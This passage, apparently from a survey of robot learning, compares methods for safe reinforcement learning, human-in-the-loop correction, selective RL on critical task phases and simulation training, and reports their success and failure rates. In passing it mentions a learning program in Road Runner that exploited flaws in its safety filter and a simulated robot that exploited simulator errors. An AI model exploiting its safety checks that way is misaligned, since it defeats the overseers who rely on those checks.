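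Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulations and on a surgical robot, whose arm had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. They measured the ratio of successes to constraint violations. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the surgical robot, it was three times that of the next best method, with three runs per method. The ratio measures how well a method balances safety and progress, but a robot with a high ratio may still violate constraints often.

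To record violations for the navigation tasks and the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task in which an arm pulls a block out from among others, they added random noise to the controls near the block so that the arm would probably topple something. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task, though 1,000 were enough. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000, and it was also much worse without the initial training on violations.

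In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor instead in such cases.

Legged robots need less data on failures because engineers have good approximate models of how they fall. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, Google, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that switches to a recovery policy when its height or tilt suggests a fall, and switches back once a physics model predicts that it will stay safe. The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had begun learning in simulation. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero for the energy-saving walk, but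 only from 82.5% to 67.5% for balancing, where the robot still relied heavily on it.

Yang penalised the robot for triggering the recovery policy, to teach it to stay safe by itself, but such a penalty may not always help. *SAFTER* (2026) tests a filtered navigation policy in three settings, each less like the training environment than the last. The policy succeeded in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of trials. When trained without the reward term that discourages corrections, it succeeded less often in the most familiar setting (95.6%) but more often in the other two (94.4% and 76.2%). A policy that has learned to avoid corrections in one setting may have trouble in another where it needs them.

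### Failure-Aware RL

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to a robot that has already learned a task from demonstrations and is improving by trial and error. It focuses on failures that a person has to fix, such as spilled water, broken glass or an object knocked out of reach.

Before practice, the developer collects three kinds of demonstration. Successful attempts train the task policy. Escapes from near-failures train the recovery policy. Failures, together with the successes, train a world model that predicts what follows from an action and whether it is a failure. During practice, the world model imagines the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

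C_H = E[c_t + γc_{t+1} + … + γ^H c_{t+H}]

If C_H exceeds a limit, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead of the task policy's. The task policy keeps learning, but the recovery policy and world model stay fixed because there is too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy safely.

Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a simulated benchmark with four tasks. During a million steps of practice on each task, their method had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same RL method without failure avoidance. The table shows the number of episodes with failures for their method and for a version that replaces the world model with a critic like the one in Recovery RL.

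| Task | What counts as a failure | Failure episodes with world model | With Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | The puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 |
| Kick a ball into a goal | The ball leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 |
| Push a fragile object behind a wall | The object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Push an object past a vase | Anything hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

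Looking a few steps ahead helps, especially with a rolling ball, but even 879 failures would be unacceptable in a home, let alone 3,393. Three established constrained-RL methods earned far less reward than Failure-Aware RL when they started from the same trained policy. The best of the three ended the puck task with a return of about 420, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL.

Li and colleagues ran three similar tasks on a physical arm: pushing an object past a wall, pushing one around a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven artificial turf. Over 50 practice episodes per task, adding failure avoidance reduced failures by an average of 73.1%. This figure is based on time steps in a failed state rather than failed episodes, so one long collision may count several times.

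They also report an average performance gain of 11.3% from before practice to after it, though the comparison method improved too.

| Task on the physical arm | Return without failure avoidance, before and after | Return with Failure-Aware RL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing past a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Pushing around a moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kicking a ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

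By the same calculation, the method without failure avoidance gained about 15%, though from a lower start. Failure-Aware RL finished ahead on two of the three tasks. The results suggest that a robot can avoid most of these failures and still learn nearly as much, but they don't show that avoiding failures makes it learn faster.

Li and colleagues do offer a proof that it should. They show that failure avoidance adds at least

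p × δ × (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

to the improvement in the policy, where p is the average chance that the task policy picks a risky action, δ is how much better safe actions are than risky ones, and ε_rec is how often the recovery policy fails to give a safe action. The proof assumes that δ is positive, so that safe actions also serve the task better. In Road Runner, the opposite was true. A robot that earns more by working fast around glasses may be in the same position.

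An outside test produced more mixed results. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added failure-aware RL to HIL-SERL, the RL system that learns from human corrections, and trained an arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The intervention rate fell from 34.3% to 24.6%, but success also fell, from 81% to 77%. With 20 test episodes per task, the drop in success could easily be due to chance. Deng and colleagues argue that much of the human work in such training goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress, which a failure predictor isn't designed to catch. Their method, which also intervenes when progress stalls, reduced the intervention rate to 14.6% and reached 88% success.

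### Where the failure data comes from

For each physical task, a person teleoperated the arm into the failures it was likely to run into during practice. Li and colleagues report that this took only 10 to 20 minutes for each kind of demonstration, or 30 to 60 minutes per task. The failures did little damage because the "fragile" object was only assumed to be fragile. Nobody could collect failures this way for a robot that hands knives to people. The operator also has to guess which failures will come up.

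Leaving the failures out is a poor option because world models trained mostly on successes tend to predict success whatever the robot does, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took recordings of an arm picking up and placing a cup, altered the movements partway through, for example by releasing the cup early, and ran the altered versions on the arm. A world model further trained only on successes predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failing movements. After training that included 90 executed failures, the number fell to 10.

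The type of failure data also matters. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training a model on 140 failures made by altering successful attempts with training it on 140 failures that a policy had produced by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model rated successful actions an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones after training on the altered attempts, but only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's own failures. The model may learn more from altered attempts because they include two outcomes from the same starting point, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

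As the model got better at predicting failures, it also raised more false alarms. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of successful attempts that it predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. A recovery policy that acted on those predictions would interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded. Training on failures from cup tasks also did not clearly improve predictions for picking up a cube, so a developer may need to collect new failure data for each task.

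A safety filter can learn from simulated failures without anyone getting hurt. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) learned from 3,000 scripted simulated trajectories, 1,286 of them failures, and it intervenes earlier when its world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes methods that use a generative world model to turn recorded successes into synthetic failures and then discard the implausible ones. These methods avoid real accidents only if the world model can already depict failure correctly, and the cup experiment gives reason to doubt that it can.

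### When a filter confuses the policy

A safety filter can make a robot fail at its task even while keeping it safe. When the filter pushes the arm away from an obstacle, it can cause distribution shift by moving the arm into a state that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. Of these, 50 were ordinary, and the other 150 were, depending on the method being tested, more ordinary demonstrations, varied ones that took curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way, or avoidance demonstrations that went around a blocking obstacle. The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision in 20 trials.

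| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

In trials with ordinary demonstrations, the filter reduced the share involving a collision from 100% to zero. It also reduced the share in which π0.5 closed the drawer from 45%, including trials with collisions, to 5%.

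Varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance with the same amount of data, and collecting them did not require staging hazards or running an unsafe policy. With obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions, both kinds of added data still beat ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points. Some of the advantage also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations with 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials.

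These policies had finished learning before the test. A robot that learns by trial and error can also learn from the places where its filter takes it, but it starts with the same gap in its data. The perfect safety record also depends on the camera detecting the obstacle. The filter models only the end of the arm, so the elbow could still hit something.

The filter was still necessary after training on varied data. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 collided in 20% of trials after training on varied demonstrations and in 35% after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates were 50% and 65%, respectively.

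## Reinforcement learning confined to selected parts of a task

Pretrained policies often handle most of a task well and then fail in a short phase that needs precision. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to clear two bowls from a table. One arm had to pick up each bowl and pass it to the other arm, which put it in a drying basket. The robot typically failed by missing the second bowl or dropping it while passing it between the grippers. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the success rate only from 20% to 30%. In another task, the robot had to push a peg held in one gripper into a socket held in the other. It was tested with 50, 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations and failed all 30 trials each time.

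Deng and colleagues saw a similar contrast between tasks. A VLA they fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task picked up an eggplant in 95% of trials, but pushed a computer's memory module into its slot in only 10%.

Selective reinforcement learning applies trial and error only to selected phases of a task, such as passing a bowl, and leaves the rest to an existing policy. Passing a bowl takes a few seconds, so the robot can practise it many times an hour, and the reward comes soon after the actions that earned it. The robot also tries unusual movements in far fewer situations than if it practised the whole task.

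### Practice with a person ready to step in

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a physical robot can master short, precise tasks in a few hours of practice. Their system, HIL-SERL, works in four steps:

1. A person operates the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
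2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. Training draws half of each batch from demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything recorded during practice.

Corrections appear in both halves of the batch, so they influence training more than their share of the recorded time would. HIL-SERL uses the reward to learn which actions lead to success, whoever took them, whereas HG-DAgger simply copies the corrections. Because the policy tries random actions while it learns, the arm runs under impedance control, with a limit on how far each command can push it.

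The table shows five of the 12 tasks, with 100 test trials per method.

| Task | Practice time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 seconds |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 seconds |
| Fit a panel to a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 seconds |
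| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 → 13.6 seconds |
| Fit a timing belt on pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 seconds |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 tasks, and only the timing belt took more than 2.5 hours of practice. By the 3/n rule, 100 successes in a row put the failure rate on a task below about 3%.

Luo and colleagues report an average of 49.7% for imitation learning. Two of the 12 tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, are too fast for a person to correct, so they compared RL with ordinary behaviour cloning on those. On the other ten, they compared it with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of practice episodes as RL and a similar number of interventions, and averaged 54%. This is strong evidence that RL can achieve more than imitation with the same human effort, at least on short tasks with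 a clear end.

The robot still needed human help to learn by trial and error. When Luo and colleagues tested it on three tasks without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object in every trial, inserted the memory module in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard panel.

In practice, HIL-SERL already confined reinforcement learning to parts of a task, because Luo and colleagues had divided the work into short segments. The memory module started in the gripper, and scripted movements connected the four parts of the motherboard task. The computer booted afterwards, so hours of trial and error had not ruined its components.

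### Lower scores in later tests

Other groups have reported much lower success rates for HIL-SERL when they used it as a baseline. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran it on five tasks with a different arm. It averaged 58%, ranging from 85% for pressing down a toaster's handle to 10% for moving a part from one peg to another. Deng and colleagues measured 81%, which was closer to the original result.

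Liu and colleagues blame the way HIL-SERL assigns credit. If the robot grips a plug badly, a person takes over, and the attempt succeeds, the final reward raises the estimated value of everything that came before, including the bad grip. Luo and colleagues had similarly warned that if the person keeps making long interventions that finish the task, the robot overestimates the value of its situation and training becomes unstable.

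Liu and colleagues' method, PACT, looks for stretches before an intervention in which the robot's progress went backwards, and lowers their estimated value. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's correction and away from the action the policy would have taken. Average success rose to 82.5%, and the intervention rate fell from 47% to 32%.

Misplaced credit is probably only part of the explanation. HIL-SERL overestimated returns nearly twice as much on an insertion task, where it succeeded 73% of the time, as on the peg task, where it succeeded 10% of the time. PACT's value estimates were further from the actual returns on average than HIL-SERL's, but they were too low instead of too high. PACT's advantage may therefore come more from caution than from accuracy, much as GAINS benefited from judging actions by their worse outcomes.

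Differences in the tests also matter. Deng and colleagues counted a memory module as inserted only once it had latched, which HIL-SERL achieved in 85% of 20 trials. Luo and colleagues stopped before the latch to make the task easy to reset. HIL-SERL may also have needed more practice on the peg task, since Liu and colleagues ran it for 143 minutes, while the timing belt had taken Luo and colleagues six hours. The method also depends on the person who intervenes, and HIL-SERL's developers were presumably better at this than a group using it for comparison.

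*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific diagnosis of a HIL-SERL failure, in which the robot could not learn to plug in an Ethernet cable. The robot chose 50 actions a second, compared with 10 in the original system. Training passes the reward back one decision at a time, so a five-second phase involves 250 decisions instead of 50. The setup also lacked the bounding box that confined the original robot's movements to a small region. HIL-SERL's perfect scores seem to depend on engineering that makes each problem small, and a developer who changes the robot has to do that engineering again.

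Human interventions also take up a person's attention. AutoSERL replaces them with automatic ones, and UniIntervene, the method by Deng and colleagues that cut HIL-SERL's intervention rate by more than half, automates most of them. UniIntervene predicts the outcome of the robot's current action and estimates how valuable that outcome is. If the value has barely risen over several steps, the system searches its records of earlier intervention episodes for a similar situation, retrieves a better state that the robot later reached, and steers the robot towards it. The robot may not recover well from a kind of failure that those records don't cover. Deng and colleagues still want a person present for rare or unsafe failures.

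### Small corrections to a large policy

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task without using what a large VLA has already learned. RL Token, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, combines a small network with a VLA. The developer first fine-tunes the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of task demonstrations. An encoder learns to compress the VLA's internal features into a single vector, the RL token, from which a decoder must be able to reconstruct them. The developer then freezes the VLA and the encoder before practice begins.

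An attempt starts with the VLA in control. When the difficult phase begins, a person hands control to a small network called the actor. The actor receives the RL token, the robot's own position and the next actions that the VLA proposes, and it outputs ten actions, which cover a fifth of a second. A second small network, the critic, learns to predict success from the results. Training adjusts the actor's parameters θ to minimise the average of

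−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the token together with the robot's position, *a* is the actor's ten actions, ã is the VLA's proposal for the same ten, and Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. The first term favours actions with a high Q, and the second penalises departures from the VLA's proposal, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

If Q rises by g for each unit of distance from ã, the best action is g/(2β) away from ã, so doubling β halves the distance. But the penalty doesn't cap this distance. If the critic wrongly predicts a large benefit from an unusual movement, the actor can still move far from the proposal.

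Choosing ten actions at a time also shortens the learning problem that HIL-SERL failed to solve, because five seconds at 50 actions a second require 25 decisions instead of 250. During training, the actor receives the VLA's proposal only half of the time, to keep it from simply copying the VLA.

Xu and colleagues tested four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task takes 30 to 120 seconds, of which the critical phase takes 5 to 20 seconds. The robot practised for 400 to 1,000 episodes, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. The success rate in the critical phase of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already fairly reliable at plugging in the charger and the Ethernet cable, and practice mainly made it faster at those tasks, by up to three times.

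In the Ethernet cable task, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA had tended to approach the port, back off and try again. The actor learned to press the connector in and wiggle it when it caught, a behavior that no demonstration contained.

Removing the penalty for deviating from the VLA's proposal hurt performance more than any other change to the method. Without the proposal as an input, the actor eventually did as well on the Ethernet task but failed much more often during training. Staying close to a competent policy thus reduces both the damage done in training and the time it takes.

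People still had to reset the scene, decide when the critical phase had begun, step in when necessary, and mark each attempt as a success or failure. To let the system run without a person, Xu and colleagues can train the VLA on those decisions about timing so that it predicts when to hand over control.

### Handing over control

The program may hand over control too late, when it shouldn't, or with the robot in a position that the next controller never practised from. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing with a system called RouteRLT. A VLA controls the robot by default, and small specialists trained as in RL Token take over for phases such as picking up a connector or inserting it. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the attempt so far, repeatedly predicts which controller should act.

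If the network picks a specialist while the VLA is in control, the switch is immediate, and the program discards the VLA's queued actions because the VLA planned them from an older camera image. On the physical robot, the specialist keeps control until the network rejects it three times in a row. Once the specialist has held control for 30 steps, a single rejection is enough. ThriftyDAgger similarly uses different conditions for switching in each direction.

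In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported a physical test in which an arm had 60 seconds to pick up a connector and push it into a port with 1 millimetre of clearance. RouteRLT succeeded in 23 of 35 trials (65.7%). The baseline, a compact VLA called SmolVLA that was fine-tuned on 48 demonstrations and worked alone, succeeded in 3 (8.6%). RouteRLT used the same fine-tuned model, but its specialists had also learned from 70 of the VLA's own attempts, further trial and error, and human corrections, and its selector had learned from 15 extra labelled trajectories. The baseline received none of this additional data, so the result shows that the full system works but gives little indication of how much the learned handovers contribute.

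A simulated test better isolates the effect of the handovers. Over 130 episodes, the VLA alone succeeded 110 times and RouteRLT 119 times. When RouteRLT had to wait for the current controller to finish its queued actions before switching, it succeeded 112 times, so a short delay removed most of the improvement. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Zhu and colleagues selected the specialist by its success on the same benchmark.

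When specialists intervene, they can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. In 2,357 simulated episodes with altered objects, lighting and other conditions, RouteRLT completed 226 that the VLA had failed, but failed 137 that the VLA had completed, about 13% of the VLA's successes. Four other VLAs, most of which already succeeded in nearly all the standard tasks, improved little or not at all with RouteRLT, and two of the VLAs did slightly worse on the longer tasks.

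The problem of starting positions appeared on the physical robot, where each pickup left the connector at a slightly different angle in the gripper. Some of these grasps fell outside what the insertion specialist had practised, so Zhu and colleagues had to retrain both specialists and the selector on continuous attempts. Phases practised separately still depend on each other when the robot does the whole task.

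### Putting the skill back into one policy

Jiang and colleagues try to remove the handovers. In November 2026, they reported that specialists trained with RL Token succeeded in all 30 trials on each of six tasks, including clearing the bowls, but moved jerkily. Each new phase would also need another specialist. Their method, REPAIR, uses the specialists as temporary teachers and then discards them, leaving a single VLA.

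The obvious way to do this is to record successful runs by the specialist and clone them. With ten runs of the peg-and-socket task, this gave 60% success, and the VLA copied the jerky movements too. REPAIR asks the specialist for eight new proposals in each recorded situation instead. The specialist's critic scores them, and the VLA learns from all eight with weights

w_i = exp(A_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(A_j/τ)

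where A_i is the number of standard deviations by which proposal *i* scores above the average of the eight. Jiang and colleagues set τ to 0.1, so a proposal one standard deviation better than another gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its weight. In practice, the VLA learns mostly from the best one or two.

The VLA then attempts the task by itself while the specialist, without taking control, proposes actions for the situations the VLA encounters. This is DAgger with a trained specialist as the expert. Unlike a person, the specialist can label actions well without feedback from the arm.

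| What the VLA learned from in the critical phase | Success on the peg-and-socket task |
|---|---|
| The specialist's recorded actions | 60% |
| One new proposal per situation | 66.7% |
| Eight proposals with equal weights | 76.7% |
| Eight proposals weighted by the critic | 90% |
| Weighted proposals, plus ten attempts by the VLA | 100% |

REPAIR had a 100% success rate on all six tasks, with 30% to 68% less jerk than the specialists. HG-DAgger, which also used 50 attempts per task after the initial demonstrations, had success rates between 60% and 100%. Thirty successes out of 30 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so REPAIR may be slightly worse than the specialists, or better.

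The VLA's own attempts were especially useful. On the bowl task, ten specialist runs and ten of the VLA's attempts together gave 100%, while 50 specialist runs gave 90%. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in their racing game.

Distillation also makes dangerous behavior harder to remove. If a specialist learns a dangerous behavior, a developer can switch off that specialist without changing the VLA. Once the VLA has learned the behavior too, the developer has to restore an older version or retrain it.

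### Practising the whole task

Selective RL is not the only way for a VLA to learn from its own attempts. In November 2025, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced RECAP, which updates the entire policy. It learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, in repeated rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and correct some attempts along the way.
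2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The system uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold, and trains the VLA on all the data with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, it always receives the "better" label.

The measure behind the label is the advantage,

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

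where each step costs one point, so r is −1 until the task ends, and V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the model predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. Bad attempts remain useful, since the VLA learns what "worse" actions look like. RECAP labels all human corrections as good, which assumes that the person always acts well.

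RECAP handled much longer tasks than the insertions in HIL-SERL and RL Token. The robot folded 11 types of laundry, made espresso with a commercial machine, and assembled and labelled cardboard boxes for a factory. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, it completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as before it practised, and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

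These results took many attempts. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. T-shirts and shorts took fewer attempts and no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts each increased the number folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, raised the success rate to 97%.

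Amin and colleagues state that the system still relies on people for reward labels, corrections and resets. It also starts from a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. RECAP and RL Token come from the same company, but neither paper compares the two methods. RECAP seems to suit tasks where small delays and mistakes occur throughout, while selective RL seems to suit tasks where one phase causes most failures.

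### What remains dangerous

Confining RL to one phase reduces exploration. On the RL Token tasks, the robot explores for 5 to 20 seconds per attempt and otherwise follows an unchanged VLA. Evidence about the VLA's safety in the other phases also remains valid, but only partly, because a specialist may leave the robot in an unfamiliar position when the VLA resumes control. RECAP, by contrast, changes the policy in those phases too.

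RECAP has one safety advantage over HIL-SERL and RL Token, which update their policies while the robot is practising. It retrains between rounds of data collection, so a developer can test each new version before it runs near people.

Developers choose the critical phase because the robot fails there, and failures in such a phase can be the most harmful in the task. These phases usually involve contact, where a mistake of a millimetre matters. If practice raised success steadily from 20% to 65% over 1,000 attempts, the robot would fail about 575 times unless somebody stepped in. That many failures would cost little if the robot were driving screws, but would be unacceptable if it were bringing a spoon to somebody's mouth, even though that phase is just as short.

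The reward in these systems also depends only on whether the task succeeds. A robot that forces a plate into a rack and chips it gets the same reward as one that places it gently, and usually gets it sooner. In RL Token, the robot discovered that wiggling an Ethernet connector helped seat it. The same pressure could break a wine glass, and nobody would have seen the movement in the demonstrations beforehand.

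Limits on force and position therefore remain necessary during the selected phase. HIL-SERL limited force with an impedance controller and position with a bounding box. A penalty for deviating from the VLA's proposed action can't replace these limits, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe.

Training on only part of a task makes dangerous practice easier to set up. A robot learning to hand over a knife could practise just the last few seconds, with a blunt copy and a dummy hand behind a fence. Xu and colleagues began similarly, resetting the robot to just before the critical phase and varying its starting position only slightly. They then had to continue training on complete attempts for the screw and the zip tie, because the VLA reached the critical phase in a wider range of positions. Complete attempts at the knife handover would eventually have to include a real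 person's hand.

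## Simulation and recordings of people

A robot can practise handing over a knife in simulation without risk of cutting anyone. Developers can also record people handing knives to each other and train the robot on the recordings. Neither method needs a working robot, so both can provide training data before a robot works well enough to collect its own. But simulated contact differs from real contact, and a recording of a person contains no robot commands and usually no force measurements.

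### How a simulator works

A physics simulator stores the position, velocity, mass and shape of everything in a computed scene and moves time forward in steps of a few milliseconds. For an object of mass m, a step of length Δt works roughly like this:

v′ = v + (F/m) × Δt

x′ = x + v′ × Δt

Here x is the object's position, v is its velocity, and F is the total force on it; x′ and v′ are the position and velocity after the step. A renderer then draws what the robot's cameras would see.

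F is hard to calculate when objects touch. A common rule for friction is that two surfaces don't slide as long as the sideways force is at most μ times the force pressing them together, where μ depends on the materials. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram cup from the sides, each pressing with a force N. The cup stays in place if

2μN ≥ mg

where mg is the cup's weight, about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the real cup is more slippery and μ is 0.3, each finger needs 4.9 newtons. A policy that learned in simulation to press with 3.5 newtons would drop the real cup. This is a small example of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

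The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the properties of the simulation from one attempt to the next. If ξ stands for these properties and p(ξ) for the range the developer chose, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)}[R(π, ξ)]

which is the average reward over all the simulated worlds. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.8, a policy that always presses with 5 newtons never drops the cup. Developers randomise lighting, textures and camera positions for the same reason, so that the policy doesn't depend on one particular appearance.

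Randomisation has a drawback, because a grip firm enough to hold the most slippery cup may crush a paper one. It also covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRANSIC* that developers can't identify and randomise every physical parameter that matters.

Simulated practice is fast because a computer can simulate many robots at once. For example, 4,000 simulated robots practising at normal speed for three hours together gain about 1.4 years of experience.

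### Walking

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (March 2025) describes how the robot company Figure trained its humanoid to walk in simulation. One policy controlled thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, which walked over varied terrain and had to cope with trips, slips and shoves. The reward favoured reaching the requested speed, saving power, staying upright when pushed, and matching recordings of human walking. Figure then ran the policy on ten physical robots without further training. It reports reliable walking across the fleet but gives no failure rate.

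Walking suits simulation because engineers know the robot's own body well, and the body matters more than anything else in the scene. The robot can also earn some reward from its first wobbly step. Figure's policy relies on the robot's sense of its own joints and movement, so simulated images don't need to look real. The physical robot also measures the torque in its joints about a thousand times a second and corrects for differences between the simulated and real motors. Understanding AI reports that practically every company making humanoids now teaches them to walk in simulation.

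Handling objects is harder in all of these respects. The robot needs to see, and the properties of an unfamiliar cup matter as much as those of the arm. Random movements rarely achieve anything that earns a reward, as in the hammering experiment from 2017. The simulated robot learned to hammer with the help of extra rewards, but it used an awkward grip that probably would not work in reality, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. A robot practising in simulation can find the mistakes of its simulator, just as a program learning Road Runner by trial and error found the mistakes of its safety filter.

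### A manipulation policy without real data

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested whether enough variety could make up for these problems. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), they avoided random trials by having a scripted planner perform the tasks. The planner read the exact position of every object from the simulator. From a large set of precomputed grasps, it discarded those that would cause a collision or that the arm couldn't reach, then carried out one of the rest. If it dropped the object, it tried again up to three times. A VLA called MolmoBot then learned to imitate only the successful attempts from camera images.

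The dataset has 1.7 million episodes, or 5,704 hours, from 94,200 simulated environments. The program varied the lighting, textures, friction, cameras and starting positions, and added small errors to the planner's movements so that the data would include recoveries. The data cost an estimated $2 to $5 per hour. With 100 graphics processors, the program generated 88 hours of experience per hour. Ai2 describes this as 2.6 times the speed of real-world collection, assuming 100 people each produce 20 minutes of usable data an hour.

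The researchers tested the policies on a physical arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The arm had to put objects such as a mug, a banana or a roll of tape in or on a container. The table compares MolmoBot with two policies from Physical Intelligence that were trained on real data. It also includes a copy of the older of these two, π0, that Ai2 trained only on simulated data.

| Policy | Training data | All four rooms, 120 trials | Kitchen only, 30 trials |
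|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% | 70% |
| Copy of π0 | Simulated | 46.7% | 53% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% | 63% |
| π0 | Real | 9.2% | 20% |

MolmoBot did this without any data from a real robot, which many roboticists would have thought unlikely. The comparison between the two versions of π0 is especially informative because they have the same architecture. But the results don't show that simulated data is generally better than real data. π0.5 did nearly as well as MolmoBot in the kitchen, where the camera stood roughly where it does in the real training data. Much of π0.5's disadvantage elsewhere may come from unfamiliar camera positions, which Ai2 had randomised. MolmoBot and the copy of π0 both learned from simulated data, but their results differed greatly, which suggests that the choice of model matters about as much as the data.

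Opening doors went less well. In simulation, a policy trained only for doors opened 77.7% of them. On a physical robot with wheels and two arms, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults affected five of the nine trials, so the true gap between simulation and the physical robot is probably smaller than measured.

Ai2 also tested which kinds of variety help, using a simpler task in which the arm only had to pick something up. More demonstrations improved success on the physical arm. More types of object helped in simulation but hardly at all in reality, and more environments made little difference in either. This counts against the idea that variety closes the gap, although each simulated environment contained several rooms and the smallest set may already have been varied enough. In another test, two ways of representing the arm's movements did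 equally well in simulation, but one was much better on the physical arm, so a developer could not have identified the better one from simulated scores alone.

The researchers limited the study to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because simulators handle these well. They say reliable deployment may still require data from the place where the robot will work, including the robot's failures and human interventions.

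### Correcting a simulated policy

TRANSIC, the method by Jiang and colleagues, uses human corrections to close the gap. It has three stages:

1. A teacher policy learns the task in simulation by trial and error, with access to the exact positions of all objects. A student policy learns to imitate it from 3D points like those a real depth camera provides.
2. The student runs on the physical robot while a person watches, takes over when it goes wrong, and corrects it.
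3. A second, smaller policy learns only the corrections, and a gate learns when to apply them.

The robot's action is then

a = a_sim + g × a_corr

where a_sim is the action from the simulated policy, a_corr the learned correction, and g is 1 when the gate judges that a correction is necessary and 0 otherwise. The simulated policy itself doesn't change.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four steps in assembling a small table, with 20 trials each. All the methods in the results table began with training in simulation.

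| Task | Simulated policy alone | With randomisation | With HG-DAgger | With TRANSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
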